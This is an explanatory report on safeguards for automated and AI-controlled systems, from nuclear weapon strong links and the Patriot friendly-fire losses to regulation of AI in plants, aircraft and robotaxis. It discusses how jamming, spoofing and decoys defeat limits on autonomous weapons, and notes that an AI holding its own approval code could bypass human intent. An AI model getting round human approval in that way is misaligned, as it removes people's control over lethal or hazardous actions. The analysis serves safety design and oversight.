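Each extra switch makes an accidental detonation a thousand times less likely and lowers reliability by only another 0.1%. But the figures in the middle column are correct only if the switches fail independently. If one accident closes all three, the weapon is no better protected than it would be with one switch, though it still has the lower reliability of three.

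### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) uses declassified Sandia reports to explain what happened inside each bomb. The crew had left both bombs set to "safe". As the aircraft came apart, lanyards pulled out the safing pins, a step that normally required a person, and both bombs began their arming sequence.

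One bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact. According to Weaver, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a low-voltage arm/safe switch, stayed at "safe" and prevented a detonation.

The other bomb fell without its parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact with the ground turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the switch needed to work.

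Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969, did not consider it a success for layered safeguards, even though the switch on the first bomb worked, because the same kind of switch had failed on other flights through shorted wires or human error. The accident had defeated three safeguards together, a common cause failure, so only that switch prevented a detonation. The safeguards' specification was also flawed, since devices that respond to a fall can't distinguish a bomb dropped on purpose from one that fell out of a broken aircraft.

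### Strong links, weak links and one in a million

In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits on the probability of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its arming signals. American nuclear weapons still have to meet these limits.

| Environment | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Storage, transport, a container dropped two inches | 10⁻⁹ per weapon lifetime |
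| Abnormal | Aircraft crash, fire, lightning, a bullet | 10⁻⁶ per accident |

By the 3/p rule, showing directly that the chance of a nuclear detonation is below one in a million per accident would take three million accidents without one. Weaver counts five accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents in the following decade. Thirty-five fair tests without a nuclear detonation would support a limit of only about 9% per accident. These were not fair tests, because crews kept the nuclear material of most early bombs separate until shortly before use.

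Sandia's safety engineers stopped relying on accident statistics and began burning and crushing components. They found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Nobody could list every way such connections might form, so the engineers looked for a design whose behaviour they could predict without knowing the details of the accident.

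The design encloses the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy, and the space inside is called the exclusion region. A strong link is a gate in the barrier that opens only for one complex pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to reproduce. The link locks in the safe position if it receives the wrong pattern. Modern weapons have two strong links, one that opens for a signal of human intent and another that opens for a signal showing that the weapon has followed the expected flight path.

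A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails in an accident before the strong links or the barrier do. The broken contacts in the second Goldsboro bomb had this effect by luck. With a weak link, engineers don't need to know how hot a fire will get. If the weak link fails at 200°C and the barrier at 600°C (figures chosen for illustration), a slow fire and a fierce one both disable the weapon before they breach the barrier. A fire that heats only one side could still reverse the order, so designers try to put the weak link beside the strong link.

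Weaver explains that two safety subsystems that each fail one time in 1,000 together meet the one-in-a-million limit if their failures are independent. If 1% of one subsystem's failures also disable the other, the combined figure is about 11 in a million. Testing each subsystem alone won't reveal these shared failures, so the claim that the pair meets the limit still depends partly on engineers' understanding of how the parts fail. Fitting the design also took a long time. In 1990, more than twenty years after Sandia proposed it, only half of the American stockpile had it.

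Strong links are meant to prevent accidents. The Department of Defense has separate standards for inadvertent arming and for deliberate arming, such as by a thief or a crew acting without orders. A permissive action link guards against deliberate arming with a coded lock on the weapon. Someone higher in the chain of command holds the code, so even a crew with complete physical access can't arm the weapon alone. Under a two-person rule, nobody has access alone, so each person can notice if the other does something wrong.

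Designers keep the pattern for the intent strong link out of the weapon, so a human has to enter it. The same reasoning applies to an AI controller, because if it held its own approval code, it could open the gate by itself, and the gate would no longer show that any person wanted the attack. Even a perfect intent signal shows only that somebody gave the order, so the gate will also open for a mistaken order.

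### Limits on an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Some have existed for decades, including ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, points out that these older systems follow fixed rules whose results engineers can trace. Newer weapons recognise targets with trained neural networks, which may fail unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. Commanders try to contain that risk by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and when.

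Recent cases show that limits on where a weapon may attack, or on what it may attack, can offer little protection. Near Bakhmut, a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The only limit was on the area. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a drone to a particular petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider reports that its AI, apparently trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the target on the final stretch of the flight. The drone failed to get around a building, exploded nearby and killed three civilians. It was limited by both place and target class, but neither limit protected the people at the station, because the operators had chosen a civilian site.

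Even well-chosen limits have to work against an enemy who interferes with them.

| Limit | If the enemy jams signals | If the enemy sends false signals | If the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The weapon loses its position and may drift out | It attacks outside the area while its receiver shows it inside | Soldiers leave and civilians remain |
| Time | An onboard clock still works | False satellite time could extend the attack | The enemy waits |
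| Target class | A camera still works | A camera is unaffected | Decoys attract the weapon and disguises hide real targets |
| Abort link | The order to stop never arrives | A false order stops a valid attack | The enemy jams whenever an attack begins |
| Self-deactivation when contact is lost | The weapon stops | A copied signal keeps it active | The enemy jams to disarm every weapon |

An area limit needs a margin, like the trip point on the small tank. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres a second and has to end its flight within 60 seconds of losing a trustworthy position. It can travel 1.8 kilometres in that time, so in a zone 10 kilometres square, it may attack only within the inner 6.4-kilometre square, which is 41% of the area. The margin doesn't help against false position signals, because the drone doesn't detect that its position is wrong. A small battery sets a cruder limit that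 is harder to defeat. With enough charge for 20 minutes, the drone can't get more than 36 kilometres from its launch point in still air, whatever position its receiver shows.

An enemy can create the need to abort and disable the abort link at the same time. ARI notes that the strongest military case for autonomy is that a weapon can continue when jamming cuts its communications, which is also when nobody can call it back. If the link fails 1% of the time without jamming and always fails during jamming, and 80% of the occasions for recalling a drone arise during jamming, then about 80% of recalls will fail.

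The alternative is for the weapon to stop unless it holds a current signed permission, which lasts, say, 30 seconds. Jamming then causes a stop instead of preventing one, but an enemy with a jammer can stop every such weapon. An armed force that adopts this design therefore gives up much of the reason for buying an autonomous weapon. This is the Always/Never problem again, with an opponent who can make either failure more likely.

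"Stop" is also hard to define for a drone in flight. A drone that switches off its fuse and falls leaves explosives where a child may find them, and one that destroys itself scatters fragments over whatever is below. Either mechanism can also fail, and if one drone in 50 does not deactivate, 10,000 lost drones would leave 200 live charges on the ground.

### When holding fire is the hazard

An air-defence battery has no safe state of the kind the petrol tank has. If it holds fire, the incoming missile lands.

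Suppose a radar track is either a missile that will kill 18 people or a friendly aircraft with a crew of two, and an interceptor always hits. Firing saves more lives on average when the probability of a missile is above 10% (2 / (2 + 18)). If the missile would land in empty desert, there is no reason to fire, however certain the operators are that it is a missile. A simple interlock can't contain the right threshold, because the threshold depends on where the missile is going and who else is in the air.

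American forces encountered both hazards in Iraq in 2003 with the Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. After it had destroyed two friendly aircraft, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the decision did no harm, which Hawley attributes to luck.

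### Approval and veto

Human authorisation of an attack means that a person with the authority to order it, who knows what the target is and why it is a target, takes a deliberate action without which the weapon cannot fire. Launching a drone that will choose its own target does not meet this definition, because the person launching it doesn't know what it will attack. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three members of the US House introduced a bill in July 2026 to require humans to make the final decision on lethal force.

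People often describe the Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes in similar terms, and the operator may see the same screen in both. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator approves, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

Suppose an operator pays attention 70% of the time, and an attentive operator recognises 80% of false targets and never rejects a real one. If firing requires the operator's approval, the battery fires on a false target only when the operator is attentive and mistaken. If the battery fires by default and the operator can only veto, it fires on a false target unless the operator is attentive and right. The third row describes an operator who approves everything by habit.

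| Control | False targets fired on | Real missiles not fired on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | 14% | 30% |
| Supervision with a veto | 44% | 0% |
| Approval by habit | 100% | 0% |

Requiring an operator's approval to fire is much safer for friendly aircraft than giving the operator a veto, but much more dangerous for the people under a missile. It is safer for the aircraft only while the operator really checks before approving. If the operator approves every time, the aircraft are less protected than they would be with a veto that was occasionally used.

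### The Patriot losses of 2003

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification system, received no reply, and fired in self-defence. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died.

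The battery's crew followed the rules of engagement. But the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending aircraft could meet those criteria. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably in its power supply, that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry thought the lack of direct links to headquarters might also have made it harder to get the missing codes.

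The crew had also learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders improvised an interlock in response. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". They wanted a second look before each attack. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

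The standby setting blocked firing while it was on, but it was flawed because one action both prepared the launcher and released the weapon. A nuclear strong link would not have opened in response to an order to get ready, because it needs a separate signal of intent to fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. He had warned the Army in 1992 about using automatic mode in this way, but after the Patriot's use in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead reduced the crews' experience and training. GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said some of the officers' skills in tracking other aircraft had wasted away because of twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

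The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriots also shot down two coalition aircraft. That was about one loss for every 20,000 of the 41,000 flights coalition aircraft made in the same 30 days, but it meant that two of eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A target classifier needs an extremely low false-alarm rate when almost everything it observes is friendly. The board also found that the main identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and recommended more operator control.

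That recommendation is sound only if operators can use the control. Hawley wrote that under-trained crews turn a supervised weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". The Army later taught crews to question the computer, but did not lengthen their training much. In tests of later software, similar mistakes still occurred when events did not follow the script.

### Why people approve what the computer proposes

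Experiments outside the military suggest that the Patriot crews were not unusual. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of the same events. When accurate instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

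A check that lets 65% of bad recommendations through reduces their number by a factor of only about 1.5, far below the factor of ten that HSE usually credits to an operator who answers an alarm. The result may not apply to soldiers, because the participants were students in a simulator and no lives depended on their answers. But the students made the error even though the correct reading was displayed.

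In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to air defence, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator defer to AI more than no course would.

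The number of targets an AI proposes also limits how long people can spend reviewing each one. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. This was a warning rather than a measurement, but simple arithmetic illustrates the problem. For example, twenty analysts working eight hours each have 160 hours a day. They would have under ten minutes per target if an AI proposed 1,000 targets a day, and under two minutes if it proposed 5,000. The records would look the same in both cases, with a human approval for every target.

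### Human approval as an interlock

The argument for relying on human approval is the same as the argument for an independent safeguard, except that a person replaces the automatic trip. It holds only if that person has enough time, information and competence to make the decision, and is free to refuse.

ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. A fixed minimum would at least stop a weapon from firing before anyone had read the screen, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision. The operator needs enough time for whichever check would expose the error. For the Tornado, that might have been a few more seconds of watching its flight path, or a radio call to someone who could see the whole airspace.

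More time to decide does not help operators if all their information comes from the system that made the mistake. The Patriot crew saw a track that the system had already labelled an anti-radiation missile, and the only independent check, a reply from the aircraft, was missing because of a fault on board. The crew's equipment and rules treated the missing reply as evidence of an enemy, although it meant only that the aircraft's identity was unknown. A useful approval screen would show the raw track, the reasons for the classification and what the system had failed to find out.

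Making operators competent is harder than giving them a better screen. An operator who watches a reliable system for months gets almost no practice at the rare decisions that matter. Major General Vane, an Army commander, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that anyone can stay reliably vigilant under those conditions and is no longer sure what training would be adequate for the role.

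A "no" button alone doesn't make an operator free to refuse. Crews whose doctrine is to fire early, and who may die if a real missile gets through, are under pressure to approve. Refusing also requires an explanation that approving usually doesn't. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" that forms when a machine takes over part of the decision and nobody feels fully responsible for the result.

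An armed force can test all four conditions together by injecting faults, as the depot does with its trip. It can insert false targets into exercises without telling the operators, then count how many they approve. If they reject all of 30 varied false targets, their approval rate for such targets is probably below 10%. A log of 1,000 consecutive approvals is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many of those proposals were wrong.

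### The reply from fast defence and human error

Defenders of automation answer that some attacks leave no time for approval, and Hawley agrees, despite the criticism in *Patriot Wars*. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, requiring approval for each shot only changes who bears the risk, because operators will be overwhelmed and people who could have been saved will die.

People also misidentify targets when no computer is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two of their own side. The reports agreed, but they came from tired people looking at the same hillside and expecting to see the enemy.

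Ramos thinks an AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting one make the decision. The safest combination is the one that worked for the robot's camera, where the AI could add stops but not cancel them. Suppose a person and an AI would each attack a wrong target one time in 20. If both have to agree, they attack it one time in 400 when their errors are independent, and about one time in 67 when the errors have a correlation of 0.26, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between different AI models. Both rates are lower than the person's alone. The drawback is that both must also recognise a real target before it can be attacked, which is tolerable for a platoon that can wait but much less so for a battery under missile attack.

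Ramos would accept autonomous weapons in uncluttered surroundings such as the open ocean or high altitude. The Patriot missile system shows that "in the air" is too broad a category. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar was a threat. The Army then used that mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

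Instead of approving each shot, a commander can approve automatic fire for a limited period, so that fewer friendly aircraft are exposed to it. In the 2003 war, coalition aircraft made about 57 flights an hour. If a battery had been in automatic mode for only two hours of the month, during a missile attack, about 114 flights would have been exposed. At that war's error rate, the chance of losing a friendly aircraft would have been about one in 180, compared with two expected losses over the full month. Safe corridors for returning aircraft, which the Defense Science Board also recommended, would reduce the risk further.

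This gives the person minutes instead of seconds to decide, but the warning of an attack must come from a source other than the battery's own radar. The false missile that led to the loss of the F-18 appeared on that radar, and a commander relying on it would have switched to automatic mode at the wrong moment. A satellite that detects the heat of a launch would not have shown the false missile.

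## Who must approve an AI-controlled plant

A depot can meet the first five premises of the independent-safeguard argument on the day it opens, then violate one of them with its next software update. The sixth premise is therefore that someone with the power to stop operation checks that the other five stay true. In civil industry, the law largely determines whether that is a regulator, an outside assessor, or only the company that wants to run the plant.

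### Four regimes

Prescriptive rules specify what a plant must have or do. For example, a rule might require an independent high-level trip on every petrol tank, and an inspector then checks that it is there.

In a safety-case regime, the operator writes a structured argument, with evidence, that the plant is acceptably safe for a stated use, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Britain brought in this approach for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

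Under third-party certification, an outside assessor decides whether the product meets the requirements, and the manufacturer usually chooses and pays that assessor. Under self-declaration, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a statement that the product meets the requirements, and keeps the evidence in case an authority asks for it.

| Regime | Who holds the evidence | Who can refuse | What triggers a new review |
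|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rules | The operator | An inspector who finds a breach, often after the plant has started | A change that the rule names |
| Safety case | The operator and the regulator | The regulator, before start-up and afterwards | A change that affects the argument, or a fixed period, often five years |
| Third-party certification | The manufacturer and the assessor | The assessor, before sale | A change to the certified design, or the certificate's expiry |
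| Self-declaration | The company that signs | Nobody beforehand, though an authority can step in later | Whatever the company judges to be significant |

Suppose the supplier of the tank's AI sends an update that fills the tank to 14.6 metres instead of 14.2. Demands on the trip become ten times as frequent, and so do overflows. The plant still satisfies the rule that requires a trip, and the trip's certificate is still valid because nobody has changed the trip. If the AI's supplier declares its own compliance, it has to decide whether the update matters, and it may not know how small a gap this depot left between the fill level and the overflow level.

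A safety case has to state how often the AI will place a demand on the trip. The new version no longer matches that figure, so the change should be detectable from the safety case. But somebody has to notice the mismatch, and the supplier may install the update overnight.

### American plants review themselves

Two federal rules cover process safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has had a standard protecting workers since 1992, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule protecting the public nearby. Neither mentions AI. Both require a company that holds enough of a dangerous substance to analyse its hazards, update the analysis at least every five years and keep its safety equipment in working order. No federal official has to approve the analysis before the plant starts. OSHA can inspect plants and fine companies, but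 it needs a court order to stop work that poses an imminent danger.

These rules can still apply to an AI controller through their "management of change" requirements. Before a company alters a process's technology or equipment, it must record the technical basis for the change and the effect on safety, unless the change is a "replacement in kind" that satisfies the original design specification. A new valve of the same type qualifies, but a retrained model can hardly qualify because it has no complete specification to satisfy. A careful company would therefore review every model update, while a less careful one could log the update as software maintenance. No outsider would see either decision without an inspection.

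Neither rule would cover the petrol depot if it were in the United States. OSHA exempts flammable liquids in unrefrigerated tanks at atmospheric pressure, and EPA excludes petrol stored for use as engine fuel. In October 2009 a petrol tank overflowed at the Caribbean Petroleum depot in Puerto Rico and the vapour exploded, much as it had at Buncefield. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents but can't make rules, recommended stricter federal regulation of these depots.

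### Europe's AI Act and the waterworks

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

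Fuel depots and chemical plants are not on that list, so an AI that fills petrol tanks is not high-risk under this heading, though similar software that doses chlorine at a waterworks may be. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that even in the listed sectors, not every AI system is high-risk.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The supplier determines the intended purpose, and software that only improves performance or automates work has no safety function. If a supplier sells the chlorine controller as a way to save money on chemicals, the controller falls outside the first half of the definition. The second half still covers it, because a failure that caused a tenfold overdose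 could injure people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) interprets the new wording the same way.

If an independent interlock stops the pump before the dose becomes dangerous, the supplier can argue that a failure of the AI endangers nobody. It is unclear whether a court would accept this legal form of the independent-safeguard argument. If one did, the supplier would avoid the high-risk duties because of a device it might never have seen. The interlock contains no AI, so the AI Act would not require anyone to show that it works. Any such requirement would have to come from other law.

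A waterworks AI that counts as high-risk still needs no outside approval. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk in their own right, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. For the rest, the supplier assesses its own system, keeps the file and signs the declaration. National authorities can demand the evidence later and order the system off the market.

Older systems get more time to comply. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a chlorine controller in November 2027, a private waterworks can buy another unit of the same design in 2035 without the high-risk duties applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Any significant change to the design ends the exemption. This is a sensible trigger for review, but it gives suppliers a reason to leave a flawed model alone or to describe a large update as a small one.

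The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it does not exempt trials at a working plant.

### Machines that keep learning

Factory machines come under a different law, the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA (2025). It requires third-party assessment for six categories of product. According to a European Parliament summary, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An example would be a camera that stops a robot when somebody approaches and keeps learning in service. It is less clear whether the category covers a network whose maker fixes its weights before sale.

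The regulation also covers later changes. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. If a change that the manufacturer did not plan creates a new hazard or increases an existing one, whoever made the change may take on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that retrains the robot's camera on its own images could take on those duties.

The Omnibus removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, so that a manufacturer should need only one conformity assessment instead of two, as Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, manufacturers may use standards adopted under the AI Act as evidence of compliance until machinery has its own AI standards.

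| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, with outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for AI safety components in the listed infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, and the new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

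Assessors may have to judge self-learning safety components for about eighteen months before the detailed AI requirements apply, and the main technical specification is still a draft. The rules are also uneven, since an outside assessor must examine a self-learning device that protects one worker from a robot, while a supplier may assess its own AI safety component for a city's water supply.

### Regulators' advice on AI

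Some of the most specific advice about AI in plants has no legal force. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They "encourage" operators to understand AI's risks, ask whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. After an accident, however, a court might ask why an operator had ignored this advice.

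Under any regime, a regulator may want a record of how the AI reached its decisions, but CISA warns that a robust record may be difficult to produce. Recording every command, level reading and software version on the tank would at least show what the AI did and which version did it, even if nobody could explain why.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators each license plants and can refuse permission. In Britain, a nuclear operator has to sort its proposed modifications, whether a new pump or an AI controller, by their importance to safety, and the regulator can require its own agreement before the most important ones go ahead. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which the three regulators published jointly in September 2024, creates no new requirements. It advises developers to start from established safety engineering,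 to consider both the consequences of a failure and the AI's degree of autonomy, and to manage the model throughout its life.

### Carnegie's warning about dependence

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to manage the risks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. The comparison is fair, since many American water controllers are still exposed to the internet.

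A review of a single plant could easily miss two risks. Power grids increasingly depend on AI, and AI depends on data centres that need power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the software operators rely on to end it, a common cause failure on a regional scale. AI is also expected to displace staff gradually, leaving fewer people who can step in. A regulator might accept a plant because six operators can run it by hand, but five years later only one of them may still work there.

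Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply proven ways of making new technology safer to AI in infrastructure now, before dependence makes mistakes too expensive to reverse. They think the investment boom can cover the cost. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, also complains that industrial adoption is growing faster than security monitoring. Lee's company, Dragos, sells such monitoring, but the point matters for approval because an operator can hardly declare its AI safe without knowing where in the plant it is running.

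*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes bounded autonomy for AI in infrastructure. It argues that systems designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle when failures cascade beyond what their training assumed. Bounds help only if somebody enforces them, and three cases from aviation and road transport show how much enforcement can vary.

### Boeing 737 MAX: the manufacturer's staff as certifiers

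The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, called MCAS, that could overpower its pilots, although the aircraft contained no machine learning. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

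The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees took part in this, overseen by an FAA office of just over 40 people. In the early design of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, the system could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended the function to low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and those responsible for pilot training did not.

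MCAS, an automatic function, had gained four times its original authority without triggering a full new review by the regulator. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, much as a depot counts on an operator to answer an alarm. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can't overpower the pilots' controls, all of which engineers could have specified before the first crash.

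The FAA's power to stop operation wasn't enough either. According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, the FAA estimated after the first crash that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

### Nimrod: a safety case nobody tested

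On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

The safety case that BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier was the best chance to find the danger, but it did not identify it. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards in it were still open and another 30% were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read the reports when it supported signing off the safety case. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after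 thirty years of flying.

The Nimrod safety case had an author, an owner and an independent adviser, so on an organisation chart it would have looked better than self-declaration, but nobody was trying to prove it wrong. AI may worsen this problem, since a language model can draft a thousand fluent pages about a depot in an afternoon. A regulator would learn more by choosing one hazard, such as the neighbouring tank's transfer line, and checking what the document says about it against the actual equipment than by reading the whole document. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written with the people who operate the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the answer was already known.

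### Waymo: restricting a system already in service

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted before anybody was hurt. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

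After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused its freeway rides, updated the software and resumed in late July, but that fix failed. This time the company has to give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV decides whether that is enough, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo also recalled its robotaxis, Chen reported on 21 November in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (2026).

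The DMV could act more easily than the FAA for several reasons. Waymo needs a permit to operate, so the DMV could change the permit without proving in court that the cars were dangerous. It could also remove freeways from the permit and leave the city service running, a much smaller step than grounding a fleet. And it had used stronger powers before. According to a California State Assembly paper, another company, Cruise, lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver.

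The failures were also easy to see. Anyone on the road could film a car among the traffic cones, and a video of the police incident spread widely. At a petrol depot, where nobody is filming, if the AI drives a tank's level up to the trip and the trip works, the only evidence may be a line in the depot's own log. A regulator can act early on a plant only if the operator has to report demands on the trip as well as overflows.

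The DMV's power has limits. Its order applies only in California, and Waymo chose to pause freeway rides elsewhere. The tests it requires before deployment are also weak evidence about rare events. Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that rules approved in April 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for light vehicles. Even with no injury crash in that distance, the company could claim only that its rate was below one injury crash in about 17,000 miles. At the illustrative human rate of one in 250,000 miles, it would need 750,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it did no worse. The required mileage can expose an obviously bad system, but the DMV depends on what happens after deployment to find less obvious failures.

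By the same arithmetic, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters without an error to show that, with the new fix, its cars wrongly enter fewer than one construction zone in 1,000. It can collect some of them while the bar lasts, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. It should count every error that a specialist prevents as a failure.

### The case for delegation

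Defenders of delegation say regulators don't have the expertise to do this work themselves. The engineers who best understand a new system usually work for the company that built it. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The FAA's system also had a good record. Before April 2018, American airlines had gone more than nine years without a passenger dying in a crash. The shortage of expertise is probably worse for AI, because developers can pay far more than a state inspectorate, and a model may change before an outsider has finished studying it.

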